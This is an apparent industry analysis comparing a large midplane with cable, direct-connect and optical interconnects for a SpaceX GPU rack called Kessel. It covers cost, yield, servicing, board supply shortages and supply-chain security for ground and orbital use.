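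A board is closer to the centralised kind. Cables are separate parts, so a crack in one does not spread to the next. In a board, layers can separate over a wide area, and a batch of poor plating can weaken thousands of holes at once. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over the satellite's life, independently of the others, about 40% of satellites would have at least one bad pair, and most of those would lose only a few percent of one GPU's bandwidth. A fault that disabled the whole midplane in one satellite out of 100 could easily remove more computing capacity than all those bad pairs together.

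The GPUs may well fail before the board does. If one in 50 failed each year, a satellite would lose about seven of its 72 GPUs in five years, and the interconnect would have to be very unreliable to do more harm than that. Each GPU failure would also leave some of the board's links unused.

Before launch, cables are still easier to replace than a midplane. If technicians find bad pairs in a full-load NVLink test after the vibration and vacuum tests, they could replace a cable cartridge and test again. With a midplane, they would have to disconnect all 27 trays, fit another board and repeat the tests. They would also have to wait months for the board if no spare had been ordered. SpaceX would therefore want to test every flight board thoroughly before fitting 72 GPUs to it.

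If Kessel also goes into data centres on the ground, as SemiAnalysis reported, SpaceX could run many boards for months, learn which faults develop, and change the design before most of the satellites fly. It could also sort the boards it receives, sending those with no bad pairs to orbit and keeping those with one or two on Earth, where a technician can reach them.

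## Choosing between the board and the alternatives

A Vera Rubin NVL72 costs large cloud companies about $7.8 million, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. The cables that join its trays probably make up less than 1% of that. SpaceX's choice of interconnect therefore depends less on the price of the parts than on whether it can get them on time and keep the GPUs running.

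### Four ways to join the trays

The costs in this table are estimates, explained below.

| | Cable spine | Large midplane | Trays plugged together | Optical links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Stack of 27 trays, with cables behind them | Stack of 18 trays, with a board 8 to 12 mm thick behind them | No board, but switch trays about 800 mm tall | Thin fibres, plus room for the converters |
| Cost per rack | About $54,000 | $49,000 to $250,000 | No midplane, but larger switch boards | About $1.1 million |
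| Maturity | Mass production | Prototypes at this speed | In use at lower speeds | In use, but new to NVLink |
| Servicing | Remove 27 trays, replace one of four cartridges | Unplug 27 trays, replace the whole board | Replace one tray | Replace one converter or fibre |
| Actual system | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Kyber (prototype) | Cray EX | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |

According to Connector Supplier, designers originally moved from boards to cable backplanes because the Ethernet standards limit loss to 40 dB. Kessel would return to a board, and by the earlier estimate its longest route would lose about 41 dB.

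*The Hot Chip is a Rack* (Helms, 2025) rates passive copper the most reliable and least expensive option in its table of interconnects, and advises engineers to "use passive copper where you can". That advice favours cables over optics but doesn't settle the choice between cables and a midplane, since both are passive copper.

Plugging the trays directly into each other would remove the shared part. *Impulse 112G 背板连接器系统* describes connectors Molex sells for this, which fit about 100 pairs into a square inch. At that density, all 5,184 pairs would cover only 9% of the assumed midplane's face. But the connectors are rated for 112 gigabits per second, about half of NVLink's speed in each direction, and Cray's links are slower still. SpaceX would also have to redesign the switch trays completely, and every tray would have to line up with all the trays it crosses.

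Optical links cost far more. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, calculated that a Blackwell rack would need 648 transceivers at about $850 each, or $550,800 in total. Nvidia's usual profit margin would have raised the customer's price to $2.2 million. Vera Rubin has twice the bandwidth, so at the same prices it would need 1,296 transceivers costing $1.1 million. They would also draw about 40 kilowatts, by the earlier estimate.

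A newer method, co-packaged optics, puts the converters beside the chip. Helms puts its energy use at 5 to 10 picojoules per bit, compared with about 5 for passive copper. For all of a Vera Rubin rack's NVLink traffic, that works out to 10 to 21 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for copper, so co-packaged optics could use little more power than copper. The evidence on reliability is encouraging but limited. Chu and colleagues cite a Meta test equivalent to running about 15 optical switches for 11 months.

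SemiAnalysis (2026) reported from Nvidia's spring conference that the company plans to introduce co-packaged optics to NVLink in the NVL576 and NVL1152, systems that span several racks. Copper can't reach that far, but it works inside a single rack, where I-Connect007 expects it to remain the main choice until at least 2028. Kessel's 72 GPUs fit in one rack, so the realistic choice is between cables and a midplane.

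### Cables against a board, per rack

Nobody has published a price for the cable spine. In 2024 some investors estimated it at $3,000 per GPU, or $216,000 per rack, from the retail price of network cables. Patel and colleagues called that "completely wrong" and far too high. They said the cable itself is cheap, and most of the cost is in the connectors and in attaching the wires to them. If a finished pair costs $10, the four cartridges cost about $52,000. Fitting and testing for 20 hours at $100 an hour would add $2,000, for a total of about $54,000.

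The cost of a midplane depends on yield, because each good board also has to pay for the failed ones:

cost per rack = (cost of making one board ÷ yield) + parts added to a good board

For the added parts, suppose the 144 connectors cost $100 each and the frame, fitting and final test another $5,600. That makes $20,000.

The cost of making the bare board is harder to estimate. In a low case, the materials come to about $8,000, based on 41 cores at $300 per square metre and 42 sheets of prepreg at $150 per square metre, all cut slightly larger than the board. Etching, pressing, drilling, plating and testing might add $17,000, for a total of $25,000.

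For the high case, stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), an automatically compiled set of investment notes, reports a price of $27,000 per rack for the small 44-layer midplanes inside the compute trays, or $1,500 for each of the 18 trays. A board that fits upright in a tray can measure at most about 440 by 44.5 millimetres, so the price is roughly $1,740 per layer per square metre. At that rate, 84 layers of the assumed midplane cost $53,000. This probably overstates the cost of making one board, because the supplier's price includes profit and some scrap.

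The yields below are the favourable, middle and unfavourable cases from the earlier model.

| Yield | Board costs $25,000 to make | Board costs $53,000 to make |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | $49,000 | $81,000 |
| 65% | $58,000 | $102,000 |
| 23% | $129,000 | $250,000 |

In the low case, the midplane costs the same as the cables, $54,000, at a yield of 74%. In the high case, it costs more than the cables even if every board is good.

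ServerNews was therefore probably right that dropping the cables won't make the rack cheaper to produce. But the extra cost is small compared with the rack's $7.8 million price. At the middle yield, it is between $4,000 and $48,000, or at most 0.6% of the price. The worst case in the table adds 2.5%.

### Replacing a midplane in a data centre

If a midplane fails on the ground, technicians have to shut down all 72 GPUs, disconnect power and coolant, and unplug 18 compute trays from one side of the rack and nine switch trays from the other. They then unbolt the board, fit a new one, inspect its connectors, push every tray back in and test the links.

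Replacing the board is not much more work than replacing a cable cartridge, which also requires technicians to take out all 27 trays. It could be less work if Kessel's trays only have to slide back a few centimetres and the board comes out sideways. But a spare board costs $58,000 to $102,000 at the middle yield, compared with about $13,000 for one of the four cartridges.

Downtime costs less than the board if the repair is quick. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives a list price of about $10.50 per hour to rent one Blackwell GPU in this kind of rack. At that rate, losing 72 GPUs for 12 hours would cost about $9,000 in rent. Most large customers pay well below the list price, but Rubin GPUs should rent for more.

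Waiting for a replacement could cost far more. Chu and colleagues put the capital cost of a Vera Rubin system at $3.28 per GPU per hour over four years, which is about $5,700 a day for the rack. If a rack stood idle through a 16-week wait for a new board, SpaceX would waste about $635,000, so a stock of spares is worth its price. SpaceX could also keep a rack running with a few bad links switched off until a spare arrived.

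### What SpaceX would buy, and from whom

According to 财联社, SpaceX plans to buy the GPUs, CPUs, switches and networking components from Nvidia and everything else from other suppliers. It could then choose its own board makers and assemblers, have them compete on price, and change the design to suit its satellites.

Nvidia's standard rack gives customers much less freedom. Chu and colleagues write that customers can replace only the power, management and front-end network modules in the Vera Rubin compute tray, and that the replacements must have the same shape as Nvidia's. Blackwell customers could change more. The trays in Meta's version, Catalina, pair each CPU with one GPU instead of two (Arnold and Bowman, 2025). Catalina is a good precedent for custom trays, but Meta kept Nvidia's nine NVLink switch trays and did not attempt anything like an 84-layer midplane.

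The possible savings are limited because most of the money would still go to Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 per GPU and $5,000 per CPU, or $4.1 million per rack. Memory makes up about another quarter of the total, or nearly $2 million. If that figure excludes the memory inside the GPU packages, about $1.7 million is left, and part of it pays for Nvidia's switch and network chips. If SpaceX could put $1 million of parts out to tender and save 10%, it would save $100,000 per rack, enough to cover the midplane's extra cost in most of the cases above.

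The cost of memory could wipe out that saving. Each Vera CPU uses up to about 1,500 gigabytes of memory in removable modules, and nobody has reported who would buy these for Kessel. In February, Chu and colleagues estimated that this memory cost $6.77 per gigabyte at Nvidia's bulk discount and $10.63 at the market's contract price. For a fully equipped rack, the difference is about $213,000. SpaceX would probably want Nvidia to keep supplying the memory, or would need a very good contract of its own.

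Mounting the chips is another risk. In the standard rack, Nvidia's suppliers deliver boards with two GPUs and a CPU already mounted, and each board is worth $115,000 at Morgan Stanley's prices. SpaceX would instead buy bare packages and hire someone to solder them on. A rack needs 36 of these boards, so if the assembler ruined one in 100 beyond repair, the loss would average about $41,000 per rack, which is comparable to the extra cost of the midplane.

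The boards are also difficult to design. A Rubin GPU can draw 2,300 watts at about 1 volt, so its board has to deliver roughly 2,300 amps. Liquid metal carries the heat from the package to the cold plate, and Nvidia coats the surfaces with gold because the liquid metal would otherwise corrode them. If something leaked, overheated or failed to connect, SpaceX would have to work out whether the chip, the board, the midplane or the assembler was at fault. Nvidia does that work for buyers of the standard rack.

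SpaceX could get this purchasing freedom without a midplane by designing its own trays and buying cable cartridges, for which Patel and colleagues counted three suppliers in 2024. Most of the possible savings come from the purchasing plan rather than the midplane.

### What Nvidia gains and loses

Nvidia would sell the same number of chips for each Kessel as for its own rack, but it would lose its income from the surrounding boards and some of the influence it has as its suppliers' largest buyer. It could try to recover part of the lost profit by charging more for bare packages.

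ServerNews says other large customers might follow SpaceX's example. Nvidia would lose more board sales, but it could help keep customers who would otherwise develop their own chips. Nvidia already offers something similar, NVLink Fusion, which lets customers combine Nvidia's switches, copper spine and rack design with their own processors (NVIDIA, *NVLink Fusion*, 2025). Kessel would do the opposite, keeping Nvidia's processors and replacing the spine.

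SpaceX has little leverage over the price of the chips themselves. In August, Musk said the company would use only Nvidia's GPUs "because they are the best" (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs*). That makes it harder for SpaceX to threaten to buy elsewhere.

Nvidia's best argument against a custom rack is that its own is ready. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as "now in full production".

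### Boards in short supply

In late 2026, availability is a bigger obstacle than price. 钛媒体 reports that complex boards already take 16 weeks or more to arrive, and that the Global Electronics Association expects supply to stay tight until at least mid-2027.

Board makers have invested at least $10 billion in new factories in South-East Asia over the past three years, and at least as much in China. But these factories need low-loss laminate, special glass cloth and very smooth copper foil, all of which are in short supply. Drill bits also limit production because they wear out quickly. According to Stokel-Walker, China is trying to dominate the supply of foil and fine drill bits.

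钛媒体 describes three leading Chinese makers:

- **Victory Giant** has started production in part of its new capacity in Huizhou, and expects new plants in Thailand and Vietnam to begin production in stages from 2027.
- **WUS Printed Circuit** is supplying small batches of boards for signals at 224 gigabits per second, the speed of NVLink in each direction. It has begun early research on 448.
- **Shennan Circuits** is spending about 4.5 billion yuan on a project in Wuxi to make boards for AI servers and switches.

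None of the three has announced an 84-layer board made of M10, and SpaceX would be competing with their existing customers for capacity.

A delay to Nvidia's Kyber could free factory capacity for Kessel's midplane. Factories that had prepared to make Kyber's midplane would be obvious candidates to make it. 车 (2026), in *PCB/CCL更新*, a June note for the investment bank Jefferies, estimated that a delay would leave the 2027 market for AI circuit boards 5% smaller than previously forecast, and the market for their laminate 8% smaller. 车 also expected copper cable makers to benefit.

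Circuit board prices also rose by up to 40% between March and April 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs figure quoted in *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns* (Read, 2026). A 40% increase would add about $15,000 to the cost of Kessel's midplane in the low case at the middle yield.

#### Chinese boards and US security

According to Read, China makes nearly all circuit boards for AI. The US share of world production has fallen from about 30% to 4%. American officials worry that a hostile supplier could hide a malicious component between a board's layers, and the Defense Department now requires most of its purchases to come from US factories.

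A passive midplane is a worse place to hide a device than a tray's main board, because it has no chips and, if it carries no power, a device inside it would have little to run on. Sabotage through deliberately weak connections seems more plausible, and these would be hard to tell apart from ordinary defects in an 84-layer board.

The defence rule would probably not apply to racks that run Grok or serve commercial customers. But SpaceX also works for the US military, which might refuse to use satellites with Chinese boards. Only two publicly traded companies, TTM Technologies and Sanmina, make circuit boards in the United States, and they are already struggling to meet military demand. TTM told CNBC in May that it was raising prices by 5 to 25%.

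### On the ground and in orbit

On the ground, the board solves a problem that SpaceX can already solve with cables. A shorter stack of trays is useful, but power and cooling usually limit a data centre more than floor space does. The cables are in mass production, and using them doesn't stop SpaceX from choosing its own suppliers for other parts.

The number of racks also makes any delay expensive. In October, SpaceX was reportedly seeking $40 billion of debt, enough for about 5,000 Vera Rubin racks (Shilov, 2026, *SpaceX reportedly seeking $40 billion debt package for Nvidia AI hardware*). At the middle yield, the factory would have to start about 7,700 midplanes to equip them. The boards would cost between $20 million and $240 million more than cables, which SpaceX could afford. It would be much worse to have the GPUs for thousands of racks waiting for boards, because SpaceX has customers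 to serve, including Google, which has agreed to pay it $920 million a month for computing (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*).

The compact shape is worth more in orbit than on the ground, and the first satellites need far fewer boards. For 100 satellites with one rack each, SpaceX would have to start only about 435 boards even at a 23% yield. The finished midplanes would cost up to $250,000 each, or up to $25 million in total, compared with $780 million for 100 racks at the ground price. SpaceX could accept that yield and cost for the first satellites, but not if it launched anything close to the million it has planned, because it would then need far more boards in orbit than on the ground.

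Using the same board design in ground and space racks would let SpaceX test boards on Earth first and give the board maker a large order to practise on. But the ground racks would then have to use a board they don't need, perhaps with materials and finishes chosen for space. A problem at the board factory would also delay both programmes.

If Kessel's midplane is late, SpaceX can fill its data centres on the ground with standard NVL72 racks, which have the same 72 GPUs, and save the first good boards for satellites. Nvidia has no such fallback for Kyber, its delayed 144-GPU rack. Tom's Hardware reported in July that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap after customers objected.
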